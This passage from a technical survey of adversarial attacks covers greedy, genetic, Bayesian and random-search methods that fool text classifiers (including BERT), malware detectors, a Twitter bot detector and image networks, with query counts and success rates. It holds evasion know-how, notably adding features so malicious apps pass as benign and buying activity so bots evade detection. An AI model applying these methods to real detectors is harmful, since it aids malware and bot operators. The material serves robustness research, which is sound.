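### Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack

One shortcut is to decide first which words to change and only then what to replace them with. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, do this with a score-based search in two stages:

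1. Blank out each word in turn, query the text, and measure how far the probability of the original class falls. Select the $k$ words with the largest falls.
2. Take the selected positions one at a time. Try every word from a fixed dictionary in that position and keep the one most likely to change the label.

For a text of $d$ words and a dictionary of $|\mathbb{W}'|$ words, this takes about $d + k \cdot |\mathbb{W}'|$ queries to replace $k$ words. The tests used a dictionary of the 500 most frequent words, so a two-word attack on an average film review of 326 words takes about 1,326 queries. Testing every pair of positions with every pair of replacements would take 13 billion queries.

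Yang and colleagues attacked three classifiers:

| Dataset | Classes | Target model | Accuracy before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 2 | convolutional network that reads words | 90.1% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 10 | LSTM, a network that reads words in sequence | 70.8% |
| AG's News | 4 | convolutional network that reads characters | 90.1% |

Greedy Attack had the highest success rate on all three. Changing five characters reduced the news classifier's accuracy to that of random guessing. This takes only about 620 queries with an alphabet of 69 characters and an average text length of 279 characters, because the attack tries 69 characters in each position it changes rather than 500 words.

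On film reviews, changing two words lowered the classifier's accuracy by 75 percentage points. When three online workers judged each of 200 altered reviews, the accuracy of their majority vote fell by only 10.5 points.

However, the attack does not require a replacement to mean the same as the original word. In one review, it replaced "wonderfully" in "wonderfully crafted film" with "4". In another, it replaced "emotions" with "worst", and the classifier then labelled the positive review negative. Misclassifying a review because of the word "worst" is a more understandable mistake than misclassifying it because of a synonym.

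Gumbel Attack replaces the search with two trained networks, one that picks the positions and one that picks the replacements. Choosing a word normally has no useful derivative, so the "Gumbel trick" replaces the choice with a random weighted mixture of all the options that gradient descent can adjust. Once the networks are trained, the attacker can alter any number of new texts without querying the target.

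Gumbel Attack's training uses the target's gradients, so the version Yang and colleagues tested is a white-box attack. They also describe a black-box variant that learns from Greedy Attack's measurements instead, but do not report separate results for it. Gumbel Attack was the fastest method in their tests, measured in seconds rather than queries and with training time included, but it succeeded less often than Greedy Attack.

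### A genetic search over synonyms

GenAttack's first author also led an attack on text that tries to preserve the meaning. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, use a genetic algorithm whose mutation step replaces one word:

1. Pick a random word, skipping common articles and prepositions and favouring words with many close neighbours.
2. Find its eight nearest neighbours in a word embedding, which represents each word as a point in space. The embedding is adjusted so that neighbours are synonyms. Discard any that are more than 0.5 away.
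3. Use a language model to rank the rest by how well they fit the surrounding words, and keep the best four.
4. Query the target with each of these and insert the one that gives the target class the highest probability.

The search uses a population of 60 texts and runs for at most 20 generations. A child takes each word from either parent with equal probability. The search draws parents in proportion to fitness, which here is the target class's probability. Because a probability is never negative, this rule works as intended, unlike the one printed in the GenAttack paper.

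Alzantot and colleagues report running times but no query counts. Their settings imply up to 240 queries for the first population and 296 for each generation, or about 6,200 in total for an attack that reaches the generation limit.

They tested the attack on two tasks. One was classifying IMDB reviews, cut to 100 words, as positive or negative. The other was textual entailment, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The attack could change only the second sentence.

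| Task | Texts attacked | Limit on changed words | Success rate | Average share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1,000 | 20% | 97% | 14.7% |
| Textual entailment | 500 | 25% | 70% | 23% |

The second sentences averaged only nine words, so the limit usually allowed two changes. That probably explains most of the difference in success.

Applying the mutation step greedily to a single review, without a population, succeeded only 52% of the time and changed 19% of the words. This favours the genetic search, but the greedy version probably used far fewer queries, so the comparison doesn't show which method uses queries more efficiently.

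In one successful attack, "terrible" became "horrific", "kids" became "youngsters", and the classifier's prediction changed from negative to positive. When 20 volunteers judged 100 altered reviews, 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. They rated the similarity of the original and altered texts at 2.23 on average, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). That is close to the middle of the scale, although Alzantot and colleagues call the difference small.

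They also retrained the classifier with 1,000 adversarial reviews added to its training data. It learned to classify those reviews almost perfectly but was no harder to fool with new ones.

### Comparing search methods with the same substitutes

A text attack can succeed more often because it searches better or because it allows looser substitutes. Papers often change both at once. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) separated the two by running several search methods with the same lists of substitutes and the same checks on meaning and grammar.

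They used three lists. One came from neighbours in a word embedding, another from WordNet, a database of synonyms, and the third from HowNet, which describes words by their basic units of meaning. The methods were:

- **Greedy search** works as it does on black-and-white images, with every substitute for every word in place of pixel flips. Its queries grow with the square of the text's length.
- **Beam search** does the same but keeps several of the best texts after each round instead of one.
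- **Word importance ranking** scores each word once, for example by masking it, and then replaces words in that order. Its queries grow only in proportion to the text's length. Greedy Attack works in much the same way.
- **Genetic search** follows the method of Alzantot and colleagues.
- **Particle swarm optimisation** keeps a population of texts and combines each one with the best version found for it so far and the best found overall.

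The table shows results for BERT, a language model, with the WordNet substitutes. Yelp reviews are long, while SNLI, an entailment dataset, has short sentences. The attacks had no query limit, and the query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Search method | Yelp success rate | Yelp queries | SNLI success rate | SNLI queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word importance ranking, by masking | 55.3% | 232 | 47.3% | 30 |
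| Greedy | 63.2% | 1,480 | 49.6% | 19 |
| Beam search, 8 texts kept | 67.3% | 9,674 | 52.6% | 49 |
| Genetic | 62.1% | 8,257 | 52.2% | 250 |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% | 28,971 | 51.9% | 975 |

Genetic search compares poorly with greedy and beam search on text. On Yelp, greedy search succeeded slightly more often than genetic search with less than a fifth of the queries. Across 15 combinations of model, dataset and substitutes, genetic search used more queries than the eight-text beam search in 11 and had a higher success rate in only one.

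The choice of substitute words affected the success rate more than the search method did. Greedy search against BERT on Yelp succeeded 39.5% of the time with embedding neighbours, 63.2% with WordNet and 93.2% with HowNet. With any of these word sources, the best and worst search methods differed by at most 24 percentage points. The original genetic attack's 97% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well genetic search works in general. With embedding neighbours and stricter checks, the same method fooled an LSTM on 51.3% of Yelp reviews.

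Yoo and colleagues also measured success under query budgets of up to 20,000 per text on Yelp and 3,000 on SNLI and a set of short film reviews. On both sets of reviews, word importance ranking succeeded most often at small budgets, but greedy and beam search overtook it at larger ones. The genetic and particle swarm methods were less successful. On SNLI, the extra queries used to score the words for ranking did not help, because a short sentence has few words to choose between.

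They recommend greedy search with word importance ranking when time is limited or the text is longer than a few sentences, and beam search for a sentence or two. For long texts, they suggest beam search or particle swarm only if the number of queries doesn't matter.

The benefit of ranking words before replacing them varies with the source of substitutes. On Yelp with WordNet, replacing words in random order succeeded on 53.9% of texts with 118 queries. Ranking by masking succeeded only slightly more often and took twice as many queries. With HowNet, random order succeeded on only 72.3% of texts, compared with 92.3% for ranking.

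### Learning from earlier queries

Word importance ranking fixes the order at the start and changes each word at most once. If the first replacement makes another word more important, the order stays the same. *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with Blockwise Bayesian Attack, which updates its estimates as it runs.

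The attack fits a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, to the texts it has already queried. The model predicts the score of an untested text and how uncertain that prediction is. It assumes that similar texts have similar scores, and measures the similarity of texts $s$ and $s'$ with

$$K(s, s') = \sigma^2 \prod_{i} \exp\left(-\frac{\mathbf{1}[w_i \neq w'_i]}{\beta_i}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[w_i \neq w'_i]$ is 1 if the texts differ at position $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma^2$ sets the overall scale. A small $\beta_i$ means that changing word $i$ can alter the score a lot. The attack estimates each $\beta_i$ from its past queries, so it can identify which positions matter without testing each one separately. It then queries the texts with the greatest expected improvement, while keeping them different enough to be informative.

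This would be too slow for long texts, so the attack divides them into blocks of consecutive words and works on one block at a time. After it finds an adversarial text, it uses more queries to look for one with fewer changes.

Lee and colleagues compared the attack with earlier ones, using the same substitutes as each earlier attack. PWWS and TextFooler both rank words by importance. The last row is for proteins, where the "words" are amino acids and the substitutes are amino acids with similar effects on the protein's activity.

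| Target | Rival | Rival's success rate | Rival's queries | Bayesian success rate | Bayesian queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG's News | PWWS | 57.1% | 367 | 77.4% | 217 |
| BERT, IMDB | TextFooler | 99.1% | 712 | 99.6% | 339 |
| BERT, IMDB | Particle swarm | 100% | 113,343 | 100% | 352 |
| LSTM, enzyme or not | TextFooler | 83.8% | 619 | 99.8% | 285 |

Particle swarm used the most queries of any method on long texts in the 2020 benchmark, so the 300-fold reduction relative to it overstates the improvement. The roughly twofold reduction relative to the ranking methods is a better measure. On AG's News, the search took 124 of the 217 queries, and the rest were used to reduce the number of changed words.

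The substitute words remain a weak point. In one restaurant review, the attack changed "fantastic" to "gorgeous" and "clean" to "unpolluted". A reader would still recognise the praise but might find the wording odd.

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) presents GAversary, a word-level genetic attack in the line that began with Alzantot and colleagues.

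### Text attacks that use only labels

All the searches above need scores, but the attack in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) needs only the predicted label. It starts much as the Pointwise attack does, by making a large change and then undoing parts of it. It picks 30% of the positions at random and swaps in random synonyms, one at a time, until the label is wrong. Next, it tests which original words it can restore while keeping the label wrong, and ranks those words by how similar the text is to the original after each is restored.

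It then restores words in that order and stops at the first one that brings back the correct label. Pointwise would instead reapply that change and continue with the remaining words. For a 100-word text, these steps take at most about 90 queries. A genetic algorithm then improves the result, which takes more queries.

### Features that may only be added

Many malware classifiers represent a program as a list of zeros and ones, each recording whether the program has some property. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), Grosse, Papernot and colleagues adapted JSMA to such inputs. Their version only changes zeros to ones, because removing a feature could break the program. It adds features only from a permitted set, up to a fixed number.

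The search is then simpler than for images because there are only two classes, malicious and benign, and the saliency map reduces to a single derivative per feature, as in JSMA-F. At each step, the attack adds the permitted feature with the largest positive derivative for the benign class, then recomputes the derivatives. It fails if it reaches the limit or if no remaining feature has a positive derivative. Like the original JSMA, this is a white-box attack.

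The tests used DREBIN, a dataset of more than 120,000 Android apps, over 5,000 of them malicious. The classifiers reached up to 97% accuracy, and the attack made them misclassify up to 85% of malicious apps. Training on adversarial examples made most of the networks more resistant, while defensive distillation helped only a little. Reducing the number of features did not help and sometimes made the attack easier.

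Results depend strongly on the dataset. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* tested the same method with a limit of 25 added features. The method evaded the classifier every time on one dataset but only 33% of the time on a version of DREBIN. It added an average of 13.6 features on the first dataset and 1.9 on the second. If these averages include failed attempts, most failures on DREBIN occurred because the method ran out of helpful features before reaching the limit.

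### Attack as a shortest-path search

Adding the most helpful feature at each step isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change. Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees*, show when an attacker can be certain of finding it. They treat every possible input as a node in a graph, with an edge from one input to another wherever the rules allow that change. Each edge has a weight, and the attack searches for the path with the lowest total weight to any input with the wanted label.

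Uniform-cost search visits inputs in order of their cost from the starting input, so the first one it finds with the wanted label has the lowest cost. The search needs only the classifier's labels, but it has to check every input with a lower cost than that one.

A faster method, A* (pronounced "A star"), also estimates the cost still to come. It always continues from the input $v$ with the lowest

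$$g(v) + h(v)$$

where $g(v)$ is the cost so far and $h(v)$ is the estimate. The result is provably the cheapest if $h(v)$ never exceeds the true remaining cost.

Kulynych and colleagues get such an estimate by ignoring the rules. Suppose each change costs the distance it moves the input, and let $r(v)$ be the distance from $v$ to the nearest point with the wanted label if features could take any value. For the cheapest allowed adversarial input $x^*$,

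$$r(v) \le \|v - x^*\| \le C(v, x^*)$$

where $C(v, x^*)$ is the cost of the cheapest allowed route. The first step holds because removing the rules can only bring the nearest adversarial point closer. The second holds because a route with several steps can't be shorter than a straight line.

For a linear classifier with weights $w$ and offset $b$, the distance is easy to calculate:

$$r(v) = \frac{|w \cdot v + b|}{\|w\|_q}$$

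If the size of an attack is the sum of the absolute changes, $\|w\|_q$ is the largest absolute weight. Suppose an attacker must lower a score from 7 to 0, the largest absolute weight is 3, and each change has size 1. A change that lowers the score by 3 leaves a score of 4, so the remaining changes must add up to at least $4/3$, for an estimated total of $1 + 4/3 \approx 2.33$. A change that lowers the score by 1 leaves a score of 6, for an estimated total of $1 + 6/3 = 3$. A* therefore explores the first change before the second.

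The estimate requires the classifier's weights, so A* with this guarantee is a white-box attack. For non-linear classifiers, computing an exact distance can be very slow, and the faster approximation that Kulynych and colleagues tested provides no guarantee.

The attacks targeted a logistic regression model that detects Twitter bots with 87% accuracy. The model divides numbers such as an account's age or reply count into 20 ranges. Each change moves one number to the next range or switches one of six posting apps on or off. The smallest successful attack took about two changes on average.

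Given the paper's list of features, roughly 400 altered accounts are within two changes of the original, but over 600,000 are exactly six changes away. A* therefore saved little time on easy accounts and much more on hard ones. Multiplying the estimate by 5 made the search about 100 times faster. This guarantees only a result with at most five times the minimum cost, but in these tests the search always found the minimum.

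### How much a greedy search loses

Kulynych and colleagues did not run JSMA, so they did not directly measure how far it falls short. They classify the malware version of JSMA by Grosse and colleagues as hill climbing, which follows only the best option at each step and never goes back. The closest method they tested is a hill-climbing version of A*, guided by the distance estimate instead of a saliency map.

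Greedy search was much faster than A*, and every adversarial account it found had the minimum possible cost. When the classifier had to be at least 75% confident that the bot was human, some accounts cost up to 1.2 times the minimum. Greedy search may do worse on networks where the effect of one feature depends strongly on the others.

The graph can also use real prices. In a later version of the paper, the team estimated the cost of buying tweets and replies at 2 dollars each and likes and retweets at 2.5 cents each. If the attacker could only add activity, 70% of bots could evade detection, at an average minimum cost of 35.70 dollars. Only 19% could do so with 75% confidence, at an average of 57.60 dollars. Counting changed features would hide these differences in cost, since one change might cost a few cents and another over a hundred dollars.

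The same framework still works without the classifier's weights, but it loses its guarantee. Kulynych and colleagues used it to protect people from website fingerprinting, where an observer runs a classifier on encrypted traffic to guess which site someone is visiting. The defender can add dummy packets but can't remove real ones, because the page would lose content. Hill climbing guided by the classifier's scores fooled the classifier on all 577 recordings tested, adding 12 packets on average. Existing defences added up to 3,000, and all but one worked only 70% to 80% of the time.

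The paper gives no query counts for this test. The recordings averaged 1,750 packets, and there are about as many ways to add one more packet. Testing every way for each of 12 additions would take about 21,000 queries.

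## Sparse-RS and later attacks that limit the number of changed pixels

Sparse attacks change only a few features. Most older ones are too slow for large photographs. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels, so one round of greedy search would take at least that many queries. Newer attacks test random sets of pixels instead of measuring every pixel.

### CornerSearch: measure once, then combine

*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* introduced the score-based attack CornerSearch in 2019. CornerSearch still tests every pixel, but in a single pass. In a grey image, it tries each pixel in black and in white. In a colour image, it tries eight extreme colours per pixel, with red, green and blue each at zero or the maximum. It then ranks these one-pixel changes by how far each moves the scores towards a wrong class.

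Next, it draws random combinations from the top $N = 100$ changes. The change at rank $i$ has the probability

$$P(i) = \frac{2N - 2i + 1}{N^2}$$

so the attack picks the first change 199 times as often as the last. It tests many pairs, then many sets of three, and so on up to 50 pixels. A greedy search can get stuck with a poor early choice, but CornerSearch starts each combination afresh.

The paper compared several attacks on the same networks, using 1,000 test images from each dataset.

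| Attack | Access | MNIST success rate | MNIST median pixels | CIFAR-10 success rate | CIFAR-10 median pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | weights | 99.6% | 46 | 100% | 47 |
| SparseFool | weights | 100% | 12 | 100% | 12 |
| Pointwise, ten runs | labels | 92.35% | 8 | 100% | 3 |
| CornerSearch | scores | 97.38% | 7 | 99.56% | 2 |

Pointwise came within one pixel of CornerSearch although it uses only labels. JSMA did much worse here than in earlier tests, where it changed about 20 pixels on average with the easiest target class. The choice of target or the settings may explain the difference.

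Results with CornerSearch also confirmed Schott and colleagues' finding that training against L-infinity attacks can leave a network vulnerable to attacks that change only a few pixels. With up to 15 changed pixels, CornerSearch fooled an MNIST network trained this way on every image, while an ordinary network still classified 9.2% correctly.

The drawback is that the measuring stage takes 8,192 queries on a CIFAR-10 image and 401,408 on a 224-by-224 photograph before the attack tests any combinations.

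### Sparse-RS: swap pixels and keep what helps

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, removed the measuring stage altogether. "RS" stands for random search. The attacker chooses the number of pixels $k$, and the attack then runs as follows:

1. Pick $k$ pixels at random and give each a random extreme colour.
2. Restore some of them to their original colours, and give random extreme colours to the same number of new pixels.
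3. Query the image. Keep the swap if the loss falls, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack succeeds or the queries run out.

For untargeted attacks, the loss is the margin between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes. For targeted attacks, it is the negative logarithm of the target class's probability.

Sparse-RS swaps fewer pixels as the attack proceeds, following a fixed schedule. In an untargeted attack with $k = 150$ and a budget of 10,000 queries, it initially swaps about 22 pixels at a time, then 6 after 1,000 queries and 2 after 8,000. Large swaps explore quickly, but once most of the chosen pixels are useful, they are likely to remove useful ones.

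SimBA also keeps random changes that help, but it never undoes them, whereas Sparse-RS can replace a pixel it has already changed with a better one.

Like Square Attack, which some of the same researchers developed, Sparse-RS always makes the largest changes it can, so rounding pixel values to whole numbers can't undo its results. But it changes all $k$ pixels even when fewer would be enough, so an attacker who wants to change as few pixels as possible has to run it again with smaller values of $k$.

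### Why random swaps can take fewer queries than measuring

Croce and colleagues analysed the search for a linear classifier with features that are either 0 or 1. Each flip then has a fixed effect on the score. If the attack swaps one feature at a time, the expected number of queries until all $k$ chosen features are among the best $m$ out of $d$ is

$$(d-k)\,k \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{1}{(k-i)(m-i)}$$

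If an attack may flip seven pixels of a 784-pixel black-and-white image, random swaps take about 310 queries to find seven pixels among the best 50, and about 8,200 to find exactly the best seven. Measuring every pixel takes 785. Random search is therefore efficient only if many different sets of pixels can fool the classifier, which seems to be true of ordinary image networks.

### Results against earlier attacks

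The main test used 500 ImageNet photographs and a limit of 10,000 queries. Few sparse black-box attacks could handle images of this size, so Croce and colleagues adapted two white-box attacks, PGD₀ and JSMA, by estimating their gradients from queries. PGD₀ follows the gradient and keeps only the $k$ most important pixel changes after each step. Their simplified version of JSMA uses the gradient of a single loss instead of the full Jacobian. ADMM is the attack from *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples*.

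The table shows untargeted results on ResNet-50. The averages include failed attacks, which count as 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Success rate, 50 pixels | Average queries | Success rate, 150 pixels | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM | 8.8% | 9,232 | 14.2% | 8,699 |
| JSMA, estimated gradient | 29.0% | 7,509 | 49.4% | 5,617 |
| PGD₀, estimated gradient | 38.0% | 6,458 | 59.4% | 4,263 |
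| Sparse-RS | 94.6% | 1,176 | 100% | 359 |

Sparse-RS needed a median of only 150 queries when it could change 50 pixels, and 49 queries when it could change 150 pixels. On VGG-16, an older network, the medians were 88 and 25.

The extended version of the paper, *Sparse-RS* (2020), adds targeted attacks limited to 150 changed pixels and 100,000 queries. Sparse-RS succeeded on 95.6% of images against ResNet-50, with a median of 6,960 queries. JSMA with estimated gradients never succeeded. Its ranking of the pixels was probably too rough, because each random direction takes two queries, so even 100,000 queries cover only 50,000 directions in an image with 150,528 colour values.

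Sparse-RS also outperformed white-box attacks, which use the network's weights. With a limit of 50 changed pixels, ResNet-50 misclassified 95.8% of images under Sparse-RS, 81.2% under white-box PGD₀ and 39.6% under the white-box version of the simplified JSMA. These figures include images that the network misclassified without any attack. CornerSearch reached 72.0%, but it was tested on only 100 images and used 600,000 queries on each.

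The JSMA version with estimated gradients reached 44.8%, more than the white-box version, which uses exact gradients. A likely reason is that the estimated-gradient version checks a new set of pixels after every ten queries, while the white-box version builds only one set.

Sparse-RS's lead over white-box attacks is smaller when the limit applies to single colour values instead of whole pixels. With 50 values, Sparse-RS reached 88.8% and PDPGD, a white-box attack, 87.2%. In targeted attacks with 150 values, PDPGD led by 94.2% to 80.0%.

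Croce and colleagues also tested the two ABS models, the digit classifiers that had resisted the Pointwise attack best. The table gives the share of 100 images that each model misclassified when an attack could change 12 pixels.

| Attack | ABS | ABS with binarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, ten runs | 31% | 23% |
| CornerSearch | 29% | 28% |
| Sparse-RS | 55% | 51% |

Schott and colleagues had warned that a weak attack can make a classifier look robust, and this turned out to be true of their own defence. The comparison with Pointwise isn't equal, however, because Sparse-RS used the classifier's scores and up to 50,000 queries per image.

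Sparse-RS also works on binary features, where it only has to choose which features to change. The extended version of the paper tests it on the DREBIN malware data, where the attack may add up to 80 or 160 features from 233,727 permitted ones. Within 10,000 queries, Sparse-RS reached a very high success rate, and its lead over JSMA and PGD₀ with estimated gradients was largest when queries were few. Testing each permitted feature once would take more than 20 times as many queries. Both limits are much higher than the 25-feature limit in the earlier white-box tests, so the success rates are not comparable.

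### BruSLeAttack: learning which pixels matter

Sparse-RS picks new pixels at random, without using the results of earlier queries. Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2024), in *BruSLeAttack*, replace this with a Bayesian search. The attack updates its estimates of which pixels matter from the classifier's scores and uses those estimates to choose the next pixels. Blockwise Bayesian Attack uses a similar method to change words in text.

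Vo and colleagues report that BruSLeAttack outperforms Sparse-RS within 10,000 queries on both convolutional networks and transformers, the two main types of image network. *Random Logit Scaling* calls BruSLeAttack the state of the art among sparse score-based attacks and uses it to test defences, with limits of 10 and 30 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 100 and 300 on ImageNet. *GreedyPixel* (2025) also uses it as the sparse attack for comparison.

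### Why blind search can beat gradients

Researchers who test their own defences have the model's weights, but they still use Sparse-RS. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) introduced sparse-AutoAttack, a fixed set of three attacks that includes Sparse-RS and has become the standard test of robustness to pixel changes. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) calls sparse-AutoAttack the most powerful sparse attack.

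Two of the three are versions of sPGD, a white-box attack that uses gradients to adjust both the choice of pixels and their colours. One version computes the colour gradient only for the pixels it is currently changing, and the other for all pixels. The third attack is Sparse-RS. Each attack runs for 10,000 steps, and the later ones attack only the images that the earlier ones failed on.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) examines why all three are needed. The table shows some of its results as the share of images still classified correctly after each attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The first two networks were trained on images altered by sPGD.

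| Network | Pixel limit | Better sPGD version | Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against sPGD (sAT) | 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sPGD (sTRADES) | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% |
| ImageNet, XCiT transformer | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% |

A gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change, but a sparse attack may turn a pixel from black to white. On the two networks trained against sPGD, changing pixels that the gradient ranked highly tended to help the attack less than changing others. sPGD follows these bad predictions because it moves to each new image even if that image is further from success. Sparse-RS checks every swap with a query and never accepts a worse image.

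The paper uses a simple model to show how much this check matters. Suppose 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful, and an attack that changes 20 pixels must include ten helpful ones to succeed. If the gradient carries no information, an attack that accepts every step succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps. An attack that makes random swaps and checks each one needs about 300 steps on average.

Gradients help on many other networks. Sparse-RS beat both versions of the gradient-based sPGD on seven of the 12 CIFAR-10 networks but on only two of five ImageNet networks with a 50-pixel limit.

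The paper's own attack, GRS (Gradient-guided Random Search), combines the two approaches. It uses the gradient to suggest swaps but decides with the actual loss:

- It draws new pixels at random, with a moderate preference for those that the gradient ranks highly.
- It follows the gradient more closely when it chooses which pixels to remove, because these predictions are often more reliable.
- It sets each new pixel to the extreme colour that the gradient favours.
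- It doesn't propose the same pixel again until it has accepted a swap, unless it runs out of other pixels.

GRS was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack, or within one percentage point of it, in 17 of 18 main tests, with less than half the maximum computation. On the sTRADES network, GRS left 58.0% of images correctly classified, compared with 61.3% for all three standard attacks together.

GRS needs the model's weights, so an attacker who sees only outputs can't run it, but the paper's tests of its components show how much that attacker loses without gradients. In five CIFAR-10 tests, removing every use of the gradient from an early version of GRS left 1.3 to 5.9 percentage points more images correctly classified. Removing the check from the final version, so that it accepted every step, left 11.5 to 29.2 points more. The check is therefore the most valuable part of the attack, and it needs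 only scores.

Several other attacks did much worse than Sparse-RS in the same tests. On nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with a limit of 20 pixels, Sparse-RS left 6% to 18% of images correctly classified, while GreedyPixel left 48% to 69%. GreedyPixel sets the order of the pixels at the start and never revises it. σ-zero left 19% to 37%, perhaps because it tries to find the smallest change instead of using all 20 pixels.

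### Label-only attacks: SparseEvo and RLGPA

Without scores, an attacker can't tell whether a swap brought the image closer to success. Label-only sparse attacks therefore still work backwards, as Pointwise does, from an image that already has a wrong label. *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2022) combines this idea with an evolutionary search like GenAttack's. Its attack, SparseEvo, represents each candidate as a list of zeros and ones that records which pixels keep their changed colours and which return to the original. It evolves these lists instead of restoring one pixel at a time.

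Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *RLGPA*, restore pixels in groups. A large group saves queries at the start, when most changes are unnecessary, but later it is more likely to contain a necessary one. RLGPA therefore makes each group between 0.1% and 0.4% of the values that still differ from the original. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image differ, the largest groups have 13 values. Once 250 or fewer values differ, the attack tests them one by one.

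A small neural network chooses the group size and testing order for each batch of up to 32 queries. It learns from the results and keeps what it has learned for the next image.

Zhou and colleagues compared the three attacks under the same query limits. The table gives the median share of colour values that still differed from the original at the end.

| Test | Queries | Pointwise | SparseEvo | RLGPA |
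|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 500 | 0.59% | 2.15% | 0.26% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 1,000 | 42.24% | 2.10% | 8.69% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 2,000 | 22.36% | 1.81% | 0.85% |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 5,000 | 0.16% | 0.23% | 0.04% |
| ImageNet, targeted | 20,000 | 65.64% | 0.70% | 0.34% |

Pointwise beat SparseEvo in the untargeted tests despite being four years older. It failed in the targeted tests because a starting image from another class differs from the original in almost every pixel. At one query per pixel, a single pass over a 224-by-224 photograph takes about 50,000 queries, more than twice the budget.

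RLGPA made the smallest changes in every row but one. With 1,000 queries for a targeted CIFAR-10 attack, SparseEvo was well ahead.

It is less clear that RLGPA needs its neural network. Training the network on 40 images reduced the median number of changed values on 20 new images from 165 to 23. But in another test on 100 images, a fixed rule that first tests the values with the fewest failed restorations did almost as well, with a median of 25.5 compared with 24.5 for the full method. Forming new groups after each batch mattered far more, since the median rose to 128 when Zhou and colleagues kept the groups fixed.

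The targeted ImageNet results also give a rough idea of how much access to the classifier's scores helps an attack. Sparse-RS reached the target class on half of the images within 6,960 queries by changing 0.3% of the pixels. RLGPA changed a similar median share of pixels after 20,000 queries on the same type of network, but on different images.

In semantic segmentation, a model labels every pixel of a scene as road, car, person and so on, so a single query returns thousands of labels and gives an attacker much more information than one label would. Song, Go and colleagues (2026), in *SegPAR*, adapted Pointwise and SparseEvo to this task by counting an attack as successful when it changes a set share of the labels. Their own attack learns where to place extreme colours, working separately on the region of each class. It is rewarded only for labels that differ from the model's original ones,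 so changing one wrong label to another is not rewarded.

Each network's score measures how well its predicted regions overlap with the true ones, from 0 to 1. On street scenes, with about 1,000 queries per image, Pointwise reduced the score of one convolutional network from 0.798 to 0.433, SparseEvo to 0.228 and SegPAR to 0.101. SegPAR also changed the fewest pixels, 3.33% compared with over 5% for the other two. A transformer called SETR was harder to attack, and SegPAR lowered its score only from 0.780 to 0.481.

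### Patches and strokes

Scattered pixels in extreme colours look like noise and would be hard to reproduce on a real object, so other attacks change pixels in connected shapes. Patch-RS, a version of Sparse-RS by Croce and colleagues, searches for the position and colours of one square patch. With a 20-by-20 patch and 10,000 queries, it fooled ResNet-50 on 79.5% of images. Ordinary Sparse-RS fooled it on all of them by changing 150 scattered pixels, compared with 400 in the patch.

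*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) uses thin rectangles that look like scratches or pen marks. The attack adds these strokes one at a time, choosing the best of 25 random proposals for each. Once the strokes cover enough of the image, the attack removes one at a time and looks for a better replacement.

The table shows results on ResNet-50 with about 2% of the image covered and up to 10,000 queries. IMPACT is an evolutionary attack that uses several irregular patches.

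| Attack | Untargeted success rate | Average queries | Targeted success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-RS | 93.6% | 1,408 | 20.0% | 8,885 |
| IMPACT | 96.4% | 1,044 | 57.8% | 7,148 |
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 43.0% | 7,544 |

STROKE did best in the untargeted test and IMPACT in the targeted one, although STROKE also led in targeted attacks on VGG-16 and on a vision transformer. STROKE stops adding strokes when the average coverage of a batch of images reaches the limit, so some images can exceed it.

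## Whether the published query counts can be compared

On MNIST, GenAttack's median is 996 queries and SCAR's is 1,175, but this doesn't show that GenAttack is more efficient, because the two attacks have different tasks. GenAttack has to reach a chosen class and may change every pixel by up to 0.3, while SCAR succeeds with any wrong class and typically flips seven pixels completely.

### The five methods side by side

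The table marks each query figure as measured, calculated or missing. All of them are for one MNIST image.

| Method | Attacker needs | Distance limited | Goal | Queries | Fit to black-and-white images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAttack | all scores | L-infinity | targeted | median 996 (measured, grey images) | poor: a limit of 0.3 rules out any flip |
| Pointwise | labels | L0 | untargeted, or targeted from a suitable starting image | 56 to 980 for one run's resetting stage (calculated); full total missing | good: it tests complete flips |
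| JSMA, original | weights | L0 | targeted | no queries; about 16 Jacobians (calculated) | fair: derivatives can misjudge a complete flip |
| JSMA, measured derivatives | all scores | L0 | either | about 6,300 untargeted, 12,500 targeted (calculated); measured figure missing | good: one query measures one flip |
| SCAR | all scores | L0 | either | median 1,175, untargeted (measured) | designed for them |

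SCAR's figure comes from the later test by Büchel and colleagues, because Balkanski and colleagues show their MNIST query counts only as curves.

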